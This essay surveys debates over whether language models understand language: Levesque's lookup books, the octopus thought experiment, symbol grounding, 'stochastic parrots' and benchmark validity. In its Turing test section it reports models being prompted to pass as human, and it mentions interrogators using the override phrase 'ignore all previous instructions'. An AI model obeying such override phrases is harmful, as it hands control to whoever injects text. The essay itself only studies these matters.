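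Levesque's own objection is about size. In 2009 he described a simpler room, where a man who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. He uses a book, which Levesque calls Book A, with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The man turns to the chapter that matches the first number, then the section that matches the second, and so on, until he reaches the sum and copies it out. He gets the right answer every time without adding, which so far supports Searle and Block.

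But nobody could make Book A. It needs an entry for every possible list, which is

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries.

Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ of the book's 10²⁰⁰ sums. The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, which would mean 10¹²⁰ sums per atom. In 2009, the most anybody could store was about 10²⁰ entries, and a shorter book of that size would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a random list of twenty numbers.

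Book B is about the size of a pamphlet and contains a ten-by-ten table, which gives a two-digit number for any pair of digits, and procedures for using it. To combine 7 with 058, the man looks up 7 and 8 and gets 15. He keeps the 5, looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, and gets 06. He keeps the 6, looks up the 0 with the remaining 0, and gets 00. The result is 065. He does this down each column of digits, from right to left, writing down the last digit of each column's result and carrying the others. The instructions never mention addition, but Levesque claims that a man who memorises this book has learned to add.

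Levesque then varies the size of the table:

| Book | What the man looks up | Entries | Could it exist? | Is he adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The whole list of twenty numbers | 10²⁰⁰ | No | No |
| B | One pair of digits at a time | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| D | One pair of two-digit numbers at a time | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| C | The running total and the next number | 10²⁰ | Barely | Yes |

The man can use a large table and still be adding, as he does in a peculiar way with Book C. For Levesque, the important difference is that a small change would let Books B, C and D handle longer lists, while Book A can't be extended at all. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the man could look up the answer in Book C's table in a single step, and Levesque wouldn't call that adding. He concludes that people can fake a simple ability, but that beyond a certain complexity they can keep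 getting the right answers only if they have the ability. He thinks conversation in Chinese is far beyond that point.

The arithmetic seems to rule out building Block's machine. If an interrogator has only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10³⁰ possible 30-word sequences, ten billion times as many entries as Levesque thought anyone could store. A language model with a few hundred billion parameters is certainly not a list of all possible conversations. Block could reply that the machine need only be possible in principle, because his claim is about what intelligence is. He may be right, but then anyone judging a real system can ignore the machine.

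Levesque's case against Searle is weaker. Searle never said that his rules were a list of answers, and Levesque admits that nobody knows what a real book for Chinese would contain. He relies on an analogy with addition, but by his own account, the man using Book B may not know that he is adding, or even that the symbols are numbers. Levesque does not see this as a problem, because if French is Alice's first language, Bob can speak Alice's first language without knowing that he does. But knowing what the words are about seems more central to understanding Chinese than knowing what the symbols stand for is to adding. A man who gave perfect Chinese answers about hamburgers without knowing that they concerned food would lack just what Searle says he lacks. The analogy works better if understanding is an ability than if it is a mental model of the situation.

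His probabilities also depend on random lists, but people don't choose their sentences at random. They ask about the weather, their weekends and their jobs, and a fairly small collection of replies could cover a good part of a short chat.

### Action without understanding, and the reverse

A response can be right with little or no understanding behind it. A vending machine can deliver the right snack for every button thousands of times in a row, but nobody thinks it understands "B4". Levesque's example is a speaker who says nothing but "I love the Yankees!" and might pass for a fanatical baseball fan. A less obvious case is a parser that reaches the right answer through a spurious program, one that doesn't express the question's meaning.

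Liang himself notes that one can also understand a question without computing its answer. Most people who understand "What is the millionth prime?" couldn't say what it is. He separates understanding language from knowing about the world. If the parser produces the right logical form but the database has the wrong population for Texas, the answer will be wrong even though, on this account, the system understood the question. This seems to conflict with his opening definition, unless producing the logical form counts as the action.

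Some people understand a request and decline it. A pharmacist who refuses to supply a drug without a prescription has understood the customer, and so has a spy who pretends not to speak the language. Liang's definition can handle the pharmacist, because refusing is an appropriate response. But whoever decides what is appropriate needs to know what the customer meant, and the same goes for the dentist appointment in the calendar. A test of action therefore still depends on the tester to work out what was meant.

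These two mistakes need different tests. To avoid crediting a vending machine with understanding, a tester should change the request and see whether the response changes with it. To avoid failing somebody who understands but can't or won't act, the tester should ask for something else, such as a paraphrase or a list of what they would need to know to answer.

### Varied and unfamiliar requests

A stronger criterion requires appropriate responses across many new and different situations. In the calendar example, a tester might ask the assistant to clear the afternoon except for anything with Leora, repeat the request when the calendar is empty, send it just before midnight, or follow it with "Actually, leave the budget review." A habit that happens to work in one of these cases will probably fail in another, much as Pasupat and Liang's altered tables exposed programs that had reached the right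 answer by luck. This criterion is close to what Levesque means by general competence, and Liang also wants systems that can handle utterances and contexts they haven't encountered. SHRDLU meets it only when the subject is blocks.

The stronger criterion does not refute Searle or Block, who both assumed perfect responses. It is more useful for judging real machines, because every extra kind of request rules out some ways of succeeding without understanding. But any test is finite, and testers tend to try only the variations they think of. Failure is also hard to interpret, since someone who speaks excellent English may not be able to follow a conversation about cricket.

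### A Turing test that language models passed

Turing's game lets the interrogator vary the questions at will, so it might seem a good way to apply the stronger criterion. In three-party versions with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments from 2025 in which they no longer did.

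The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with the human witness and one with the machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. Half of the rounds had eight messages or fewer.

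The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

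| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%, but so would any machine if the interrogators were guessing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators usually identified it as the machine, so they were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored well above 50% in both groups, so interrogators chose it over the real person more often than not. Later in the year, the researchers ran 15-minute games with another 205 people from Prolific. GPT-5 with the persona scored 59%, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%.

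Interrogators rarely asked the sort of questions that Turing had in mind, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. In 61% they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. They most often explained their choices by the witness's style of writing, such as a typo, or by how smoothly the conversation went. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried tricks like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few did. A witness's not knowing something was one of the better reasons for thinking it was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes that people make.

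Rapaport describes three claims that can't all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models don't think. Jones and Bergen's experiment supports the second claim, and anyone who accepts it has to give up one of the others. The scores give some reason to give up the first. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 36% of the time without a description of a character to play and 73% of the time with one, and it is hard to believe that the description doubled its understanding of English. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which some interrogators judged to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, not intelligence directly.

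They also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This is reasonable, since a model that regularly misunderstood the questions would probably not have beaten a real person 73% of the time, even over small talk. The result is some evidence that the models could follow a casual conversation, but much weaker evidence that they could follow anything more demanding.

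Long work tasks are a harder test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, for a model to succeed about half the time. On its tests, which mostly involve software, the best public models now complete day-long tasks. An agent that can do this from plain instructions is not looking up stored replies, and it meets Liang's criterion over a much wider range of tasks than SHRDLU did. But these tasks have checkable answers, and an agent that writes a program can usually run it, see that it fails and try again. An assistant that cancels the wrong meeting gets no error message. Searle would still say that a man with the right rules and enough time could finish the same tasks without knowing what they were for.

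## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Searle asked whether running the right program could ever amount to understanding. Bender and Koller asked what a system could learn in the first place if its training consisted only of predicting text, as GPT-2's did in 2019. They concluded that no amount of text would teach such a system what language means. Their argument comes down to four steps:

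1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants.
2. A system that trains only on text encounters only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work out the relation.
4. So a system that trains only on text cannot learn meaning.

Since they define understanding as working out the speaker's intent from the words, such a system can't understand language either.

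The argument depends mainly on step 3. The first two steps could both be true and the conclusion false, because people often learn about things they never encounter directly. An astronomer can work out what a star contains from its light alone, since the light depends on the star's contents. What people write similarly depends on what they want and what is around them. Anyone who accepts the first two steps still needs a reason to think that text reveals less about its source than starlight does.

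### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller argue mainly through a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

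At first, A sends small talk. O can probably keep this up, because such conversation is mostly social and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well accept it. In Bender and Koller's view, A alone gives the reply its meaning, by assuming that whoever sent it meant something. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To answer, O would have to connect words with real objects and come up with something new, which it can't do.

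The story is hard to interpret because O lacks several things at once. It has never seen dry land, and it has read the messages of only two people, who may never have discussed bears. A human who had spent her whole life in a city might not be much help either. Bender and Koller therefore add two narrower cases. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but without any program's inputs or outputs. It then has to execute a new program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, and then has to answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests seem unfair. They argue that somebody who knows Java can run Java code, and that the code alone doesn't include instructions for running it.

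Bender and Koller concede that some data supplies more than form. A reading-comprehension dataset does, they say, because it states how one text relates to another. So do photographs paired with text, and records of conversations that show whether people understood each other. Some colleagues pointed out that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code gives the expected result. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn what Java means from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

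That last condition looks too strong. If the training text contains many lines like `assert add(2, 3) == 5`, a model has to learn something about what `add` does to predict the 5, and it can do this without being told what a unit test is.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first step. They point out that "justice" and "wit" don't refer to any object, and that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to objects. A country could have glass stamps, stamps too small to see, or stamps that exist only online, and anyone who knows the term could recognise these as stamps without having considered them before.

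Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role theory. A stamp, for example, is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. When credit cards arrived, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them, because they already connected stamps with paying. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach many such relations, so they think the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only from intercepted messages, knows a good deal about coconuts. It doesn't know what coconuts look like and couldn't find one, but people also talked sensibly about water for centuries before anybody knew its chemical formula. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models capture all of human meaning. They treat reference as one part of a word's role,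 which matters for some words and not others.

Bender and Koller had anticipated something like this. They compare relations among expressions to a deeper kind of syntax, and say that calling it meaning leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the separate difficulty that many networks of concepts could be equally coherent, and something has to determine which one fits our world. Someone who knew only that left and right are opposites, and that two left turns or two right turns leave you facing backwards, could swap the two words without making either statement false. Text contains plenty of clues that could settle which word is which, such as that most people write with their right hand, but they help only a reader who already knows which hand most people write with.

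It may take very few examples to break such ties. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few colour words along with the numbers computers use to display them. GPT-3 could then produce suitable numbers for other colour words, and it could do the same with directions on small grids made of text characters. The colour result is weaker evidence, because many web pages list colour names beside their codes. But GPT-3 also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids, and it can hardly have memorised those answers. Bender and Koller could reply that Patel and Pavlick's examples supplied the missing connection. Even so, if a handful of examples was enough, the model must already have had most of the structure.

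### Words that refer without the speaker's help

A word can also get its connection to the world from other people. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that a word's reference depends more on its history in a community than on what the speaker knows. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they haven't said anything. But suppose Luke, a student who has read this mistaken claim and knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel, but the word still refers to Peano because Luke got it through a chain of speakers that leads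 back to him.

A language model that trains on the sentence Luke read gets the word from the same chain. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of experience of Peano, or of apples, doesn't rule out its words referring to them. They don't claim to have shown that its "Peano" does refer to Peano. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community, which may require some intention to use words as other members do. Their final example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If he learned to write sensible messages, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to things outside the chamber.

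Izzy is a good counterexample to the claim that words can't refer to things for someone who has encountered only text. He is a worse model of the octopus before it cut the cable, because he can ask questions and see how people answer.

Mandelkern and Linzen also note that they ask whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world. Luke's text message, for example, refers to Peano even though Luke couldn't pick him out in a photograph. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that even n-gram models produce meaningful text. These simple programs choose each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in a collection of text. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, a system can produce meaningful sentences with hardly any understanding,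 so showing that a model's words refer does little to show how well it understands them.

### How much text reveals

Bender and Koller describe text as a projection of what people think, roughly as a shadow is a projection of an object, and so do Piantadosi and Hill. But Bender and Koller call it hopeless to reconstruct people's intents from the text alone, while Piantadosi and Hill reply that scientists can sometimes recover a surprising amount from a projection. They cite a 1980 physics paper that reconstructed the shape of a system with several dimensions from measurements of just one. Neither comparison shows how much meaning text preserves. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Pavlick wants researchers to settle the question by studying models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments.

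Some kinds of text reveal more about meaning than others. A programmer who writes a unit test asserts that two expressions have the same value, and usually makes sure that they do. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" similarly asserts that two descriptions refer to the same cat. In a dialogue, the reply often shows how the listener understood the question. If one character says "Could you open a window?" and another says "Sorry, it's painted shut", a reader can tell that the first was making a request.

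Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, analyzed what an ideal learner could learn from assertions. Their learner can name any two expressions and a context, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always get the right answer. This gives it far more information than any real collection of text would. After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask questions, then uses two representations and a context to decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

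Merrill and colleagues proved that the learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property they call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic is an example, since 2+6 is 8 in any sum. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through a list of every possible string of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so the learner records its position in the list. It records the same position for "4+4", so the second program can determine that the two are equal. The search always ends, because the list eventually reaches "2+6" itself.

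In most languages, an expression's value can change with its context, like "x" in a program or "tomorrow" in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of such languages and showed that no learner can represent all of them correctly. Each is Python with an extra symbol, M, that stands for a secret number, which may be infinite. The programs check whether some number n is less than M. Suppose that M is infinite, so the check is always true. The learner asks whether 10 is less than M, then 1,000, then a million, and is told "true" each time. It has to stop asking at some point. If it stops at a million, it would have received the same answers had M been 1,000,001. But the check for two million is true in the first language and false in the second, so the learner's representation must be wrong for at least one of them.

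A person who could ask only these questions would fail too. Anyone who knows M can easily run all the programs, so the proof depends on M being a secret that no finite number of assertions can reveal. The proof also requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. If only numbers up to a million matter, the learner can find M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover natural languages, though they think a similar result probably holds for them. They may well be right if understanding means perfect emulation, but by that standard people probably don't fully understand each other.

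Even in the positive result, the learner finds out only which expressions are equal. It learns that "2+6" equals "8", but not that 8 is the number of arms an octopus has. Piantadosi and Hill could count knowing such equalities as a large part of the meaning of "8", while Bender and Koller would say that the learner had not connected "8" to anything outside language.

### Symbols, numbers and the world

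In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knew no other language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more characters to look up. Harnad suggested that a machine could give its symbols meaning by connecting them to representations that come from its senses.

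Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face a version of the same problem, even though they represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers. Training adjusts these vectors according to which words occur together, so the vectors seem to be connected only to one another. They also think Harnad's solution is incomplete, because connecting "horse" to a stored image doesn't explain what makes it an image of a horse.

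Researchers use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière list five:

- connecting a word to the thing it is about
- connecting it to sights, sounds or movements
- connecting it to other words
- reaching a shared understanding with someone in a conversation
- connecting it to facts in a database

They argue that only the first solves the problem, because the others connect representations to each other but don't explain how any of them came to be about the world.

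They then ask what makes a representation about something, and take two conditions from philosophical work. The representation must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired the function of representing that thing, which makes it possible to misrepresent it. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent fire. In contrast, evolution selected some nerve cells in the brain's visual system for detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

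Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't see this indirectness as a serious weakness, because most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. The second condition is harder to meet. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it predicts the next word correctly, even if the sentence is false. For example, if the writer thinks the Earth is flat, "flat" is the correct prediction after "The Earth is".

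Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, training gives the model a function that depends on how the world is, so a false answer counts as a failure. One might object that raters can reward only what they believe, so the model's function may be to say what raters will accept. But natural selection is imprecise too. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, and those animals still represent predators. On this view, a representation can perform its function badly and still be about something.

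*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models might have succeeded just as well without referential grounding. If so, their success would not be evidence of grounding. The paper does not conclude that models understand language, and says that grounding is probably not enough for understanding.

### Bear advice since 2019

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the last problem from their octopus thought experiment. They wrote that a bear was chasing them and that they had only some sticks, and asked what to do. GPT-2 produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a scene in which a character called Robinson asks a survivalist for help. One of the five continuations included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another included advice to strap the sticks to his chest. GPT-2 had clearly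 learned which words go with bears and sticks, but its advice was unusable.

Current models answer the question about the bear easily. They typically tell A not to run, to back away slowly and look as large as possible, and to use the sticks to keep the bear at a distance if it attacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière already noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult.

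GPT-2 also failed at arithmetic. Bender and Koller had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and one contained no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. The broader claim was wrong. In May 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing some examples. The version of GPT-2 that Bender and Koller used had 774 million parameters, while LLaMA-3.1-405B has more than 500 times as many. Because that version was small, its failures were not good evidence about what a model can learn from text.

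The bear advice doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument. The models most people use have had other training besides predicting text, so the argument's conclusion doesn't apply to them. The web is also full of advice about bears, so a model could repeat some of it without working anything out. And under Bender and Koller's definition, a model can give a useful answer without recovering what the speaker meant.

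Someone who relies on that last reason, however, gives up an important part of the original argument. Bender and Koller held that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it couldn't connect its words to the world. In this they explicitly disagreed with Searle, who supposed that his room gave perfect answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that A and B might never notice the octopus. In their version, no conversation could count against the argument, and whether it succeeds depends entirely on how one defines meaning. In the original version, the octopus's replies must "eventually diverge" from those of somebody who understands. The evidence so far goes against this prediction, although "eventually" sets no time limit.

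Bender and Koller anticipated a case of this kind when they discussed systems that had learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without seeing any translations. They wrote that if these systems ever matched ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and they would have to say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent, but if people defend it by deciding that each new achievement doesn't require understanding either, the argument will have fewer and fewer implications for what models can do.

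### Pictures, ratings and tools

Few widely used systems now fit the description in step 2. Developers train many models on images as well as text, adjust them using people's ratings, and let them operate other software. Bender and Koller say that a system with such data can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. The argument therefore no longer rules out understanding in these systems, but it is still a reason to ask what each kind of training adds.

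Pictures with captions connect words to how things look, so a model can learn, for example, to count jumping dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images add information but are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine a model that learns to predict what comes next in recordings of everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. It would have far more information about the world than a model trained only on text, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world.

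Bender and Koller argue that people don't learn language from form alone, citing an observation that Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German. But television has pictures as well as speech, so if machines learned as these children do, adding pictures to text wouldn't be enough either. Bender and Koller think that children need to interact with somebody who is paying attention to the same thing. Machines may not learn like children, though, in which case the observation doesn't show what a model can learn from text.

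Ratings come closer to supplying what Bender and Koller say the octopus lacked, which was a way to form guesses about what A and B meant and test them. A model that writes a reply has in effect guessed what the user wanted, and the rating gives the training program feedback on that guess. The person who rates the reply is often not the one who wrote the request, so the test is less direct than when a child asks for juice and gets milk.

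Tools matter most when the subject is itself on a computer, because a calendar counts as something outside language under Bender and Koller's definition. If a model deletes "the budget review", checks the calendar and sees that the entry is gone, it has dealt with the thing the words refer to, much as a human assistant would. The same model may never have had any contact with a coconut. When it writes about coconuts, it is like the blind man who talks competently about red, except that he has touched many red things and can ask a friend to point at one.

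### Stochastic parrots

Many people know this argument through the phrase "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and one other co-author. They described a language model as a system that strings together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". GPT-2's advice about bears fits this description rather well.

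According to Bender (2025), the paper mostly discussed the risks of ever larger language models, including their environmental and financial costs, poorly documented training data, and the danger that fluent text would mislead people. The phrase "stochastic parrot" spread far beyond the paper and became the American Dialect Society's AI-related word of the year for 2023. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* discusses the candidates for that award.

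In March 2026, Margaret Mitchell defended the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, but narrowed what it covers. She wrote that the phrase was meant to name the error of concluding that language models are intelligent because their language is fluent. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay on LessWrong, she also distinguished language models from "AI systems", which don't count as stochastic parrots. The essay agrees that people are too quick to treat AI as human, but doubts that the phrase was intended to make that point. It regards the parrot argument as a set of claims, some of which were true of earlier systems but have since been refuted, and others that no evidence could refute.

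Mitchell's distinction between language models and AI systems is close to Bender and Koller's restriction of their argument to systems trained only on form. A chat assistant that searches the web and edits files is an AI system in Mitchell's sense, even if the language model inside it is a stochastic parrot. People who call the whole assistant a stochastic parrot therefore go further than Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the phrase.

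## What makes a test of understanding valid

Arguments about what a system could learn in principle, like the one about the octopus, don't settle what a particular system can do. For that, researchers mostly rely on benchmark scores, but they need a further argument to get from "90% correct" to "this model understands what it reads". Psychologists have studied arguments of this kind since at least the 1950s, because they also want to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as openness to new experiences.

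### From a construct to a claim

Psychologists call a quality that can't be observed directly, such as understanding, a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language model benchmarks, defining construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. By this definition, the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

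Suppose a team wants to measure reading comprehension. It first needs a definition, such as the ability to answer questions about a text from what the text states or implies. It then needs a task, perhaps a hundred short passages with a multiple-choice question about each, and a score, such as the percentage of right answers. Finally, someone uses the score to make a claim, for example that the model reads as well as a sixteen-year-old. If all the passages came from encyclopedias, the score might support a claim about reading encyclopedias but not one about reading novels or tenancy agreements.

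Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. Its creators said the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school maths but are less satisfied with its use as a measure of logical reasoning. They recommend finding out how much of the difficulty comes from reading.

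Content validity, one of several kinds of construct validity, is the extent to which a test's tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. In Schank's restaurant story, for example, the reader has to infer that the man didn't eat his burnt hamburger. A story test that didn't ask for such inferences would have low content validity, no matter how many questions it had. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) raises a similar problem for tests of whether models have learned rules, such as those that ask whether a sentence is grammatical. If the title is right, these tests leave out much of what fluent speakers know.

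Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same construct. If two teams write reading tests independently, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Discriminant validity means that scores agree less closely with tests of other constructs. If a reading test ranked models in the same order as a trivia quiz, it might be measuring general knowledge.

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. For a calendar benchmark, a researcher could check whether models with higher scores later cancel fewer wrong meetings for real users. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the setting people care about. Real calendar requests contain typing errors and refer to earlier conversations, so a benchmark of tidy, isolated sentences has less ecological validity. A test can have one of these qualities without the other.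 A vocabulary quiz looks nothing like reading a contract, but it may predict fairly well who can read one.

### A reading test without the passages

In a hypothetical case, a language model correctly answers 90 of the 100 questions on a reading test. The testers then delete the passages, keep the questions and answer options, and tell the model to give its best guess. It gets 70 right.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 four-option reading questions correctly, and still answers 70 correctly when the passages are removed. Random guessing would give about 25 right answers, so the model must be using something else. It may already know the facts, or the wrong options may be easy to spot. The ability to read a passage is therefore needed to explain only 20 of the original 90 right answers, or 22%.

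This doesn't show that the model ignored the passages. A historian who carefully reads a passage about the French Revolution could have answered most of the questions without it. The 70 questions provide no evidence either way, so only the other 30 can help measure the model's reading. If the model got the same 70 right both times, it answered 20 of those 30 correctly once it had the passages. That 67% is a better estimate of its reading than 90%.

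Each score also has a margin of error, because another hundred questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The usual approximation is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion of right answers and n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within this margin of the one that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. The margin is about 6 points for the score of 90% and 9 points for the score of 70%. For the 67%, it is about 17 points, because only 30 questions count, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50% to 84%.

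The margin for the 20-point gain depends on how many answers changed. If 20 went from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, the margin is about 8 points. If 30 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the gain is still 20 points, but the margin is about 12. In both cases the passages almost certainly helped, but the testers can't say precisely by how much. They also couldn't conclude much if a rival model scored 93%. To get the margin on a score of 90% down to 2 points, they would need about 860 questions.

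The formula assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the kind of question the testers care about. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling.

### What benchmark builders usually do

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model reduced these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how the creators of each benchmark had justified it.

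One review of benchmarks found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of all the benchmarks, 53.4% offered any evidence of validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Whether a definition is contested is partly a matter of opinion. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and it ends before long agentic tasks became common. Still, the 16.0% figure would have to be far too low for statistical care to be normal practice.

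Several of the paper's eight recommendations apply to tests of understanding. One is to define the construct and, if people disagree about it, state what doesn't count. Bean and colleagues give the example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. A team testing understanding could define it as drawing the right inferences from a text and state that this definition doesn't cover conscious experience. Readers who prefer another definition would then know what the score leaves out.

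They also recommend testing separately any other skills that a task requires, as the testers in the invented case did by deleting the passages. Formatting is another such skill, since about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a specific structure. A model that understands a question can still lose marks by getting the structure wrong. Bean and colleagues also recommend reading the wrong answers, which can reveal these errors. When the right answer is a matter of judgment, they suggest scoring that reflects how people's answers vary, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued for textual entailment.

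### Competing definitions of "the same thing"

How a contested term is defined can change which system looks best. Porada studies this in tests of coreference, which is when two expressions refer to the same thing, like "Ana" and "she". The creators of three large datasets made different decisions about what to count as coreference.

| Expressions | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
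| "He" and "the teacher" in "He is the teacher" | No | Yes | No |
| "Trees" and "trees", both meaning trees in general | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| "Grew" and a later "the growth" | Yes | No | No |

Porada trained one system, LingMess, on OntoNotes and separately on PreCo, and then tested both versions on PreCo. On a scale of 0 to 100, the version trained on PreCo scored 76.3 and the version trained on OntoNotes scored 64.2. On sentences like "He is the teacher", the scores were 63.7 and 0.8. The OntoNotes version had learned from examples that didn't count pairs like "He" and "the teacher", so its 0.8 doesn't show that it couldn't tell who the teacher was.

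Scores can also drop for reasons other than differing definitions. LingMess scored 79.5 on OntoNotes but 65.7 on OntoGUM, a dataset whose creators had converted its labels to follow the OntoNotes rules. The automatic, rule-based conversion may have caused some of that drop, but the system probably also did worse on kinds of text it hadn't seen in training.

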